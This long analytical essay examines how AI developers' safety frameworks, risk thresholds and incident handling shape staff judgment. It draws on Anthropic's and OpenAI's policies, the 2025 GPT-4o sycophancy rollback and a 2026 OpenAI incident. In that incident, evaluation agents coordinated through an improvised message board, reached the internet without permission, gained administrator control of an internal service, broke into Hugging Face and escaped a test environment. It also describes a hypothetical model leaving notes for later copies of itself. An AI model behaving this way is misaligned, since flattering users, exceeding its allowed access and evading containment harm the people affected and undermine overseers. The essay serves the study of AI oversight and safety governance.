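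The two verdicts disrupted the companies to very different degrees. Anthropic says it put the third-level safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", and it released its model. OpenAI had to put Astra under tight restrictions and pause some of the work on it, but still released the model the same month it confirmed the classification. OpenAI may have gained something from the label, since a Critical rating is a sign to customers and investors that the model is unusually capable.

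Neither company had to give up its product. Crossing one of Anthropic's higher thresholds could have forced it to, and the company never declared a model to have crossed one while the old policy was in force. This fits the claim that verdicts are biased when crossing a threshold would have serious consequences, but it could equally be because the higher thresholds describe more dangerous abilities, which fewer models will have reached. Three cases are too few to separate the two effects.

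### The eight-minute ambulance

English ambulance services provide the large number of measurements that AI developers can't. In the early 2000s the government wanted ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and it judged the services on this. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined the recorded response times. The times clustered just inside eight minutes, and the number of calls dropped sharply after that. If staff simply drove to each call and wrote down the time, the number should fall smoothly from one minute to the next.

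Bevan and Hood treated the sharp drop at exactly eight minutes as a sign that people had adjusted the records. Some clustering could be innocent, since a crew that can still meet the target may drive faster than one that has already missed it, but it is hard to see how driving alone could produce that drop. The definitions left some room for adjustment, because someone had to decide which calls counted as life-threatening and when the clock started.

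If a fixed threshold can distort the recording of something as concrete as a response time, precise definitions alone won't prevent distortion in judging whether a model gives "meaningful" help to novices. The ambulance services also had a motive much like the one Karnofsky describes, because a small difference in the recorded time had large consequences.

Nobody can run the same test on AI developers yet. Bevan and Hood could see the cliff because the services recorded many calls, whereas a developer judges a handful of models a year, often against a threshold that isn't numerical. But someone could count close calls. If a company faced ten results near a line and honest readings were equally likely to go either way, it would reach "not crossed" nine or more times only about 1 percent of the time. An outsider who saw such a record would have good reason to be suspicious, provided somebody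 had decided which cases were close before anyone knew the verdicts.

### Loosening the link between threshold and pause

Anthropic's old promise to pause always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for an imminent catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

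GovAI points out that this escape clause would also have created a bad incentive. A company that wanted to go ahead would have had to argue that its model added little to the danger, even if it added a lot. The temptation to understate the danger would have moved from the test results to the comparison with competitors.

The third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the industry-wide recommendations. If Anthropic concludes that a model meets the threshold for automated AI research, it commits to pursuing the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, but not to pausing. Staff still assess the risk, and the company publishes the assessment in its risk reports. Karnofsky expects staff to find it easier to be honest in these reports, because they only have to describe the risk,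 whatever its level. Under the old policy, he says, they would constantly have needed to argue that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic also considered relieving the pressure by keeping its promise to pause but defining the higher safeguards so loosely that they would be easy to meet. It rejected this option because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. The critics presumably agree on this point, since a company that rewrites the safeguards to fit its schedule is also choosing the variant with the convenient result.

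Anthropic also dropped one of its thresholds, which covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, if the company reached that threshold, it had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk. The new policy keeps only the higher threshold, at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to writing the affirmative case. A model that might have crossed the old threshold is now far from the remaining one.

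### The case against flexibility

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's new policy asks mainly for a "strong argument" and leaves the company to judge its own arguments. If a company only has to convince itself that a model is safe, he writes, it can always do so when the matter is important enough to it. The old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit that it hadn't done what it said. He also asks whether people who trust Anthropic with this freedom would extend it to OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. He concedes that a government veto over releases could be abused, and he doesn't claim to have found a judge that everyone could trust.

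Aysja objects that Anthropic dealt with the pressure by removing the consequence of crossing a red line. Once nothing happens when a model crosses the line, nobody has a reason to pretend it hasn't, but the company is also free to release a dangerous model. The commenter adds that companies ought to be more careful if they can't measure the risk well enough to draw red lines, but that Anthropic dropped the lines instead.

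A risk report has to weigh the benefits against the risks, but Yoav Tzfati, whom TheZvi cites, noticed that the policy doesn't oblige the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to follow the result. They could go ahead even if an honest report found that the risks outweigh the benefits.

Chris Painter of METR told *Time*, in remarks that TheZvi reproduces, that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold creates a moment for alarm, even if the staff who apply it are biased. If staff instead keep a running description of the risk, they can write honest reports that are each only slightly more worrying than the last.

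### Testing the two arguments

Karnofsky's argument implies that a company will admit more when admissions have milder consequences, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic and OpenAI both declared crossings whose consequences they could manage. Anthropic told the securities regulator in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, nine months after it stopped linking that threshold to a pause. The timing suggests that the milder consequences helped, but the models had also improved, and a company that says too little in a securities filing faces legal risks.

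The critics can cite the same episode, because a day earlier Anthropic had judged the threshold "not crossed" for its newest released model. The filing was about expected models, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but under a fixed trigger someone would have had to decide which one counted.

If the objection to flexibility is right, Anthropic will choose the reading that suits it when the wording allows more than one. A small dispute over the Claude Mythos model in spring 2026 is one test of this. When Anthropic releases a new model, its new policy requires it to discuss how the model changes the company's risk assessment. For a model in internal use, the discussion is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that one is required. The company published its update on April 7, the day it announced Mythos. An analyst argued in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion”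 of Mythos* that it had probably missed the requirement for public release. The analyst was unsure about the 30-day rule for internal use, and guessed that Anthropic would claim to have complied by relying on interpretations "at least slightly favorable to them".

The same analyst calls much of this nitpicking that matters little for catastrophic risk, and the defence is only the analyst's guess about what Anthropic would say. Even if the guess is right, it only partly supports the critics. The disputed rule is one of the more concrete ones in the new policy, with a deadline in days, yet it still left room for a convenient reading. That looks more like the problem with the ambulance clock than the problem with a vague standard such as a "strong argument".

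The critics also have to show that the old policy left less room for such readings, which is hard. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom TheZvi quotes, says the early versions contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through" on points that decided outcomes. TheZvi thinks that by the time of Claude Opus 4.6 the company was mostly relying on whether its own arguments seemed reasonable. Anthropic could also amend the policy at any time, and it did so before any model triggered a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the condition that really mattered was whether the leadership thought a pause was a good idea, because if it didn't, it would change the policy.

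If Habryka is right, the old threshold gave outsiders less protection than it seemed to, while the apparent consequences of crossing it still influenced the people who read the results. That supports Karnofsky's view that the old arrangement was distorting judgments for little benefit. But removing the consequence may not have been the best fix. A report that calls the risk high would still bring bad publicity, worried customers and attention from regulators, so staff still have some reason to prefer a mild reading. Aysja expects the conflict between commercial success and safety to grow as models become more powerful. The change has made staff less tempted to play down results, but it has also removed the clearest sign outsiders had that someone was doing so.

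The consequences of crossing a threshold can be unwelcome without being ruinous, as with the safeguards of May 2025 and the restrictions on Astra. In both cases the company applied a cautious rule to uncertain evidence. Such a rule produces false alarms, so it is workable only if the developer can bear the consequences of each one. If crossing a threshold meant halting development for years, the same rule would impose that halt on weak evidence, and staff would have every reason to abandon either the rule or the threshold. GovAI suggested meaningful consequences that Anthropic could have adopted without threatening the company, such as requiring the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability, or committing a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

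The most direct way to compare the arguments would be to give the same results to people with nothing at stake in the verdict. According to Anthropic's log of updates, version 3.2 of the policy has, since April 2026, allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. If outside reviewers regularly judge the evidence more severely than Anthropic's staff do, then dropping the pause hasn't removed the bias. But reviewers have a bias of their own, since they face no consequences for false alarms. Having them also judge some older results from models whose abilities are now well understood would show whether they or the staff had been closer to the truth.

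## Warning signs that no listed test covers

Many worries begin when someone notices a model behaving oddly in a way the current test doesn't measure. If the worry never reaches a risk report, outside reviewers can't check it the way they can check how staff read a test result.

### How a warning gets lost

Suppose an evaluator reading transcripts from a biology test sees that the model has saved a note addressed to later copies of itself. Her form covers only the biology answers, so she mentions the note to an engineer, who treats it as a stray file, deletes it and closes the ticket as a storage fault. The storage team considers the matter finished, and nobody else has a duty to ask why the model wrote the note. A week later, managers at the release meeting see that the model failed none of the listed tests and approve it.

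Everyone in this story did their job, but the engineer relabelled the warning as a storage fault, so anyone who later searches the records for misbehaviour will see only that fault.

A warning has an effect only if somebody reports it, somebody labels it correctly, somebody takes responsibility for it, and that person has the authority to hold up the work. If each of these four conditions is met 80 percent of the time, only 41 percent of warnings (0.8⁴) meet them all, so even fairly careful people can lose most of their warnings. The real loss may be smaller, because a company that handles one condition well probably handles the others well too.

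Relabelling also keeps people from seeing weak warning signs together. Three odd events might alarm anyone who knew about all of them, but not if the storage team knows about one, the network team knows about another, and only a researcher remembers the third.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them to excess. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode.

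OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training at once, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update. Automated evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, the company compared the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Experienced model designers talked to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch problems the other checks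 miss.

The automated evaluations of GPT-4o generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some designers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. The company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy.

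OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched it because users who had tried the model liked it. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

In this case the warning reached the people who made the decision, but they overruled it because it was a vague impression about style and the evidence against it was a set of favourable numbers.

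### What the good ratings were worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 updates have a serious fault like sycophancy, and that expert testers say 60 of the faulty updates and 180 of the 900 sound ones feel off. An update that feels off to the testers then has a 25 percent chance of being faulty (60 out of 240), up from 10 percent before they gave their opinion.

Good ratings in the A/B test can be evidence of a fault if the fault is that the model agrees too readily, because people tend to like being agreed with. They would be reassuring if the fault were wrong answers. Suppose 60 of 240 updates that felt off are faulty, and users approve of 90 percent of the faulty ones and 60 percent of the sound ones. Users then approve of 54 faulty updates and 108 sound ones, so an update with good ratings has a 33 percent chance of being faulty, up from 25 percent before the test. OpenAI says that user feedback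 can favour agreeable answers.

The calculation also depends on how often testers feel uneasy about sound updates. If they say that 60 percent of sound updates feel off too, their unease is no evidence of a fault, and the chance of a fault after good ratings is only 14 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, it's hard to judge how much hindsight contributed to the company's verdict that the launch "was the wrong call".

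Other explanations fit this case less well. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, though it had expected the update to be fairly subtle, which may have made people less cautious. Staff were also familiar with the hazard, since they had been discussing sycophancy. Poor handover explains part of the failure, because the research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

### The rules OpenAI changed

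In its first account, OpenAI promised changes to the model, such as training it away from sycophancy. In the second, on May 2, it also changed how it approves launches. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and said it would formally treat behaviour problems such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and it planned an optional early phase in which volunteers could try some models and report back.

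The sycophancy tests check for a fault that OpenAI has already encountered. The rule about testers' impressions could stop a fault that nobody has identified yet, but outsiders can't easily check whether an impression has ever delayed a launch.

This episode is fairly good evidence that favourable results on existing tests can outweigh a warning about something those tests don't measure. It isn't evidence that running the tests made anyone less watchful, since OpenAI was still paying experienced people to look for what the tests missed, and some of them noticed that something was wrong.

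### The OpenAI–Hugging Face timeline

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The models worked as agents, using computer tools to carry out long tasks by themselves.

Staff had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Some agents had been leaving messages for one another in an internal software service. OpenAI calls this improvised arrangement a message board in its technical report of August 26. The table is based on that report.

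| Date in 2026 | What happened or what staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing went on |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected network scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
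| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic made the service unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Leaders responsible for incidents did not know of the message board or grasp what the agents' communication meant | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice | Nothing |
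| July 19 | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert |

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

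Press accounts describe the early signs more bluntly than OpenAI does. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet. A team inside OpenAI knew, but OpenAI's account suggests that the knowledge stayed with that team and did not reach the company's leaders. If the leaders had known, the question would be why they accepted the risk.

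### What the signs looked like at the time

ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about network scanning could easily look like a test working as intended. When the service failed a week later, staff had an outage to deal with, and once they discovered the administrator-level access, a security breach. They dealt with the breach promptly and reported a flaw in the software to its maker on July 6. The unusual part was that agents had begun to work together in ways nobody had asked for, which neither "outage" nor "breach" describes.

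OpenAI has more or less conceded this point, writing that agents' behaviour can take new forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

The dates partly support the idea that categories decided what staff pursued. The June 27 sign, which had no obvious category, led to advice that the run could continue. The July 5 sign was a recognisable security breach, and staff took the service offline the same day. But it was also more serious, and the service had already stopped working, so somebody had to act whatever the category.

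The flaw that OpenAI reported on July 6 also bears on its safety framework. Agents had found and used a previously unknown weakness, showing the kind of ability that the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity describes. One flaw in one internal service may fall well short of that level, but the people who judge thresholds needed the information as much as the people who repair servers did.

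### Why the evaluations continued

Poor handover is the explanation with the most direct support, because OpenAI says its incident leaders didn't understand what the responders had seen. The people who decided to resume testing should have known about both the late-May observation and the June 27 investigation. If they didn't, they may have thought they were dealing with a software flaw that OpenAI had just fixed. This kind of failure can happen in any organisation where one shift fails to tell the next what it saw, with or without a safety framework.

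There is also evidence of haste. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a republished *New York Times* article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The *Times* reporters saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous, and they warned about monitoring in general, not about the message board. The *Times* is also suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has channels for reporting them.

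If haste explains the failure, the two employees used the judgment that a checklist is said to suppress, and executives overruled them because of a schedule. A tight schedule and a checklist can also both contribute, since people in a hurry are more likely to ask only whether a required step has failed. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and has since left, argues that the company fixes problems only after they emerge.

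Some of the lapses happened because the hazard was unfamiliar. Few people had seen large numbers of agents organise themselves through an improvised message board. But unauthorised internet access was a familiar danger, and OpenAI had built the isolated test environment partly to prevent it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", though no court has tested that allegation.

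OpenAI writes with hindsight that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes the important alert easy to pick out from the others that came to nothing, so it would help to know how many alerts the on-call staff handled that month. But the responders on June 27 did work out that agents were using the message board and moving through the network, and they misjudged how much it mattered.

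Outsiders have had little chance to check these explanations. Forlini notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study only the events of July 7 to 13. The decisions of late May, June 27 and July 5 came earlier, so OpenAI is the main source for them.

A later episode suggests that recognising a danger isn't enough. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's claim that on September 20 an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI had already strengthened its security by then and knew exactly what kind of problem this was. If the state's account is accurate, the delay came from how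 fast people could respond, or from who had the authority to stop a run.

### Columbia

In the case of the space shuttle *Columbia*, people did pursue the warning. About 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. NASA formed a team to assess the damage, and its members wanted better pictures, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. On February 1, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

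The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, counted three requests for images during the flight, none of which succeeded. A senior manager tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody, and ended the request. The engineers had sent one request through their own department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers assumed it was not urgent. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an angry email about the decision but never sent it.

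According to the board, the engineers needed images to find out how bad the damage was, but to get them they first had to show that the damage was bad enough to justify the request. NASA normally required people to prove that a flight was safe, but here the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, without the evidence that could have shown it.

Some illustrative numbers show why this demand was a mistake. Suppose a check costs 1 unit, stopping the work costs 100, and an accident costs 10,000. Suppose also that people who learn of a real danger avert the accident half the time. Stopping the work is then worthwhile if the chance of an accident is above 2 percent, since 100 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5) is 0.02. A check is worthwhile above 0.02 percent. If someone has to show that danger is more likely than not before anyone will check, the threshold for checking is 50 percent, which is 2,500 times too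 high.

On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have answered the question of whether to stop the run. Less disruptive steps were available, such as reading the agents' messages or making sure the incident leaders knew about them. A low chance of serious danger could justify both continuing the evaluation and spending an afternoon reading the message board.

Unlike OpenAI's failure, NASA's involved a familiar problem. Foam had come off the tank on many earlier flights, and because those shuttles had returned safely, managers had come to see it mainly as a repair job between missions. A familiar hazard can be as easy to dismiss as a new one, because a record of harmless events looks like proof of safety.

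The Columbia board also found pressure to keep construction of the International Space Station on schedule, so haste played a part in this case too. Engineers asked for images of the possible damage while the shuttle was still in orbit, so hindsight is a weaker explanation. Nobody can be sure the images would have saved the crew, but the board thought another shuttle might have been able to rescue them.

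The manager's search for a formal requirement best fits the charge against checklists, since a concern that met no requirement went no further. But NASA also had a written design rule that the tank should not shed debris, and it kept flying the shuttle while the tank broke that rule. If managers had enforced the rule strictly, they would have grounded the shuttle until engineers fixed the foam, which would probably have saved the crew.

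### Records that could settle the cause

So far nobody has shown that attention to listed tests caused OpenAI's lapses. For the GPT-4o update, the testers' original comments and the notes of the launch decision would be useful evidence. If a manager told the testers that only a failed evaluation could delay the launch, the list of tests kept their comments from delaying it. If managers discussed the comments at length but trusted the users more, they made an ordinary error of judgment. It would also help to know whether OpenAI cut the time that designers spent talking to models as it added automated tests.

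The most useful record for understanding the Hugging Face incident would be the instructions that the on-call staff had on June 27. If the instructions gave criteria for stopping a run, and the staff wrote that the agents' behaviour met none of them, that would be strong evidence that a list had replaced judgment. If the instructions told them to stop whenever agents did something unexpected, the staff had the authority they needed and chose not to use it. Either way, the list might be part of OpenAI's incident response plan, not its safety framework. Blaming the framework would require further evidence, such as messages from managers who refused to interrupt a required evaluation.

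The team that noticed the agents in late May could say whom it told and why the matter went no further. "We thought it was harmless", "we had a deadline" and "it wasn't part of our evaluation" would each support a different explanation. Messages from the time would be better evidence than interviews, because everyone now knows the outcome.

Some of these records may become public. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He asked for answers by October 1, 2026. The California lawsuit could also force OpenAI to hand over internal messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to a new framework for identifying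 agents that act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Even complete records of these two episodes would leave out the warnings that staff handled well. Researchers would need a sample of odd observations from the same months, including those that came to nothing, sorted by whether they fitted a listed test or an established incident category. If staff followed up the ones that fitted much more often than equally serious ones that didn't, the categories probably influenced what they paid attention to. Reviewers would have to grade the seriousness of each observation without knowing what happened next, because anyone who knows about Hugging Face will now rate a message board as very serious.

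## Whether required procedures weaken staff's own concern for safety

When no test covers a warning sign, it gets reported only if the person who sees it cares enough to mention it. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring seem to have acted out of worry, not because a procedure required it. The motivation-crowding part of the charge is that required procedures weaken that worry. This is different from competition for staff time, because someone whose concern has faded will ignore an odd result even when they have time to investigate it.

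Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) introduce motivation crowding in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* with a story told by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the US President in the early 1950s. When Friday meetings ran late, the staff willingly came back on Saturday, because the work was important and made them feel important. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, and the Saturday meetings more or less stopped. This is only Schelling's recollection, and the meetings may have stopped because whoever had to pay the overtime no longer called them.

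### Adding up the two effects

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes divide the effect of an incentive into two parts. The direct effect comes from the change in costs and benefits, and the indirect effect comes through people's own values, such as altruism, a sense of duty, or the wish to be a certain kind of person.

Suppose a rule adds 10 units of effort directly but reduces the effort people make from their own motives by 4. The total is +6, so the rule helps, but less than its designers expected. If it reduces that effort by 13, the total is −3, and the organisation would do better without the rule. If it instead strengthens people's motives and adds 3 units, an effect called crowding in, the total is +13.

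The paper's model also shows why one rule can help with some people and backfire with others. In slightly simplified form, the change in a person's motivation is:

s + λ₀(λc + s × λm)

Here s is the strength of the incentive, and λ₀ is how strongly the person's own values pushed them to act before it existed. The term λc is the proportion by which the mere presence of an incentive changes those values, and λm is the further change for each unit of s.

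Suppose a required procedure adds 10 units of motivation (s = 10) and removes a fifth of a person's own concern (λc = −0.2), ignoring λm. Someone whose concern is worth 20 loses 4, so their total motivation rises by 6. Someone whose concern is worth 65 loses 13, so theirs falls by 3. In a team with nine people of the first kind and one of the second, total motivation rises by 51, but the most worried member becomes less watchful. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite three experiments that measured people's values separately and found more crowding out among those with stronger values. Safety teams at AI developers may be especially prone to this, since people who join them presumably worry more than most.

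Weak incentives work worst in this model. If s is only 2, the person with a concern of 20 still loses 4, for a total of −2. In one experiment the paper describes, people were much less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but a moderate payment made them more willing.

When a safety framework requires a test, it directly increases effort on that test, but any loss of concern among staff mostly reduces work the framework doesn't require. A developer could therefore be worse off even if total effort rises. For example, if a requirement adds 10 units of required work and removes 4 units of other work, total effort rises by 6 units. But if each unit of the other work prevents three times as much harm as a unit of required work, the net effect on safety is 10 − 12, or −2.

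### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence for crowding out comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any children whose parents came late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels, a little under three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

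The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, worked out from the paper's figures for the individual centres.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high for the four weeks after it ended. They rose at all six centres that had the fine, while the other four showed no trend.

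One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that the fine changed what lateness meant to parents. They had seen the teacher who waited as generous and felt they shouldn't abuse her patience, but now they saw her as providing a service at a price. In this account, the fine crowded out their sense of obligation.

The other explanation is that parents learned how small the penalty was, without any change in their values. The contract had never specified what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared a serious penalty, such as the centre expelling their child. The fine showed them that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. They tested this over a few weeks, nothing else happened, and they came later still. After the fine ended, they still had no reason to fear a harsher penalty. The data couldn't separate the two explanations, so the study shows that a penalty can backfire,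 but not that it weakened anyone's conscience.

In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini gave four groups 50 questions from an IQ test and the same flat fee. Three of the groups also earned 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, and the fourth got no bonus. The 0.10-shekel group did worse than all the others, including the group with no bonus. Fear of an unknown penalty can't explain this result, which favours the idea that a small payment changes how people see a task.

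### When a late fee worked

In January 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began charging parents for late pick-ups at 32 municipal after-school centres. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 percent.

The Asnières study attributes the difference from Haifa to how the town designed its late fee. Parents sat on the working group that prepared it, and the town justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by the cost. The fee rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. The possibility of exclusion matters for the Haifa debate because no parent in Asnières could conclude that a small payment was the worst that could happen. But the town introduced these features together, so nobody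 can tell which of them worked. The study also compares one year with the next in a single town, so other changes might have contributed.

The crowding model would have predicted that a fee would weaken parents' punctuality in Asnières. Only about 0.6 percent of pick-ups there were late before the fee, against roughly 5 percent in Haifa, which suggests a stronger habit of punctuality for the fee to weaken. The comparison is rough because the French centres closed at 6:30 p.m., when more parents would have finished work. Deschamps and Pénin think the fee may even have reinforced the norm.

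Online survey experiments have also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. Respondents read about a day-care centre or an income tax return and said how they would behave with and without a fine. Fines increased their stated compliance in both cases, with very little sign of crowding out, and the effects disappeared when the fine was removed. The scenarios were hypothetical, though, and people may overestimate how much a fine would change their behaviour.

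### Imposing a minimum

A day-care fine is a price, whereas a safety framework mostly imposes requirements. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) studies something closer to a requirement. In its laboratory game, one player, the agent, has 120 points and decides how many to give up. Another player, the principal, receives two points for each point the agent gives up. A purely selfish agent gives up nothing. The principal can leave the agent free to choose or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

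On average, agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal trusted them. A minimum prevents the most selfish choices, but it also leads some generous agents to give little more than it requires. The effect on the principal's earnings didn't rise or fall steadily as the minimum increased, possibly because a low minimum offends people without securing much. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

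Other researchers later repeated the game with real payments and got weaker results. Hidden costs appeared, but they were usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. However, questionnaires describing the same situation produced answers much like the original ones. To find out why, the researchers ran a version in which 228 people received a flat fee however they played, and the hidden costs outweighed the benefits. People seem more willing to punish a distrustful boss when it costs them nothing. Salaried staff may resemble the flat-fee players in one respect, since an evaluator earns the same this month whether or not she follows up on a strange transcript.

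The harm seems to occur only under particular conditions. In the large laboratory experiment in *Finding the Cost of Control* (2013), an enforceable contract hurt the principal only when four conditions held together: agents already had a norm of high effort; the principal imposed the control unilaterally and it bore unequally on the agent; the control was too weak to compel much effort; and the agent didn't use control when playing the principal. In a related experiment, the harm from control disappeared when the minimum applied to both players.

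### Fifty experiments

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed every economic experiment they could find that allowed a test of crowding, a total of 50 studies with more than 26,000 people in 36 countries. Crowding out was more common, but 31 percent of the studies showed crowding in.

In one of these cases, Colombian villagers played a game about harvesting a shared resource. With no penalty, they took 44 percent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 percent less than selfish players would have under the same fine, so the fine seems to have strengthened their restraint.

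A survey like this can't show how often crowding happens at work. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that the experiments concern sharing and cooperation, where people have motives that an incentive can damage, and that these motives are hard to isolate outside the laboratory. Few of the experiments were designed to find out why crowding happens. The published sample may also be skewed, since journals are more interested in a fine that increases lateness than in one that reduces it.

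Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on a later book by Bowles, accepts that incentives can lead to worse behaviour but objects that "the mechanism remains largely hidden". She thinks economists need to study local institutions, because societies differ in what they take a payment to mean. Companies may likewise differ in what they take a required procedure to mean. Staff who spent years asking for a safety framework could react to it very differently from staff at an AI developer whose lawyers wrote one after a new law passed.

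### How a rule might change what people care about

One way required procedures can weaken staff's own concern for safety is by signaling distrust. Staff who must prove that they did their work may infer that their boss expected them not to do it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes classed 29 percent of the studies as consistent with incentives conveying bad news about the person who imposed them.

Another explanation is loss of autonomy, which fits 25 percent of the studies. People enjoy some work partly because they chose to do it, and a requirement can take that away even when they trust the person who imposed it. Close supervision and arbitrary deadlines have much the same effects as payment on tasks that people would otherwise enjoy. Staff who evaluate a model shortly before its release often work under both.

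A rule can also shift responsibility away from staff. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found the most evidence, in 49 percent of the studies, for framing, in which people take an incentive as a cue to what kind of situation they are in and how to behave. They link some of these cases to moral disengagement, in which people switch off their ethical standards in settings where the standards no longer seem to apply. At an AI developer, an evaluator in this state would think "it passed, so it's not my call". She may be as worried as ever about dangerous models in general, but she no longer thinks it is her job to judge this one.

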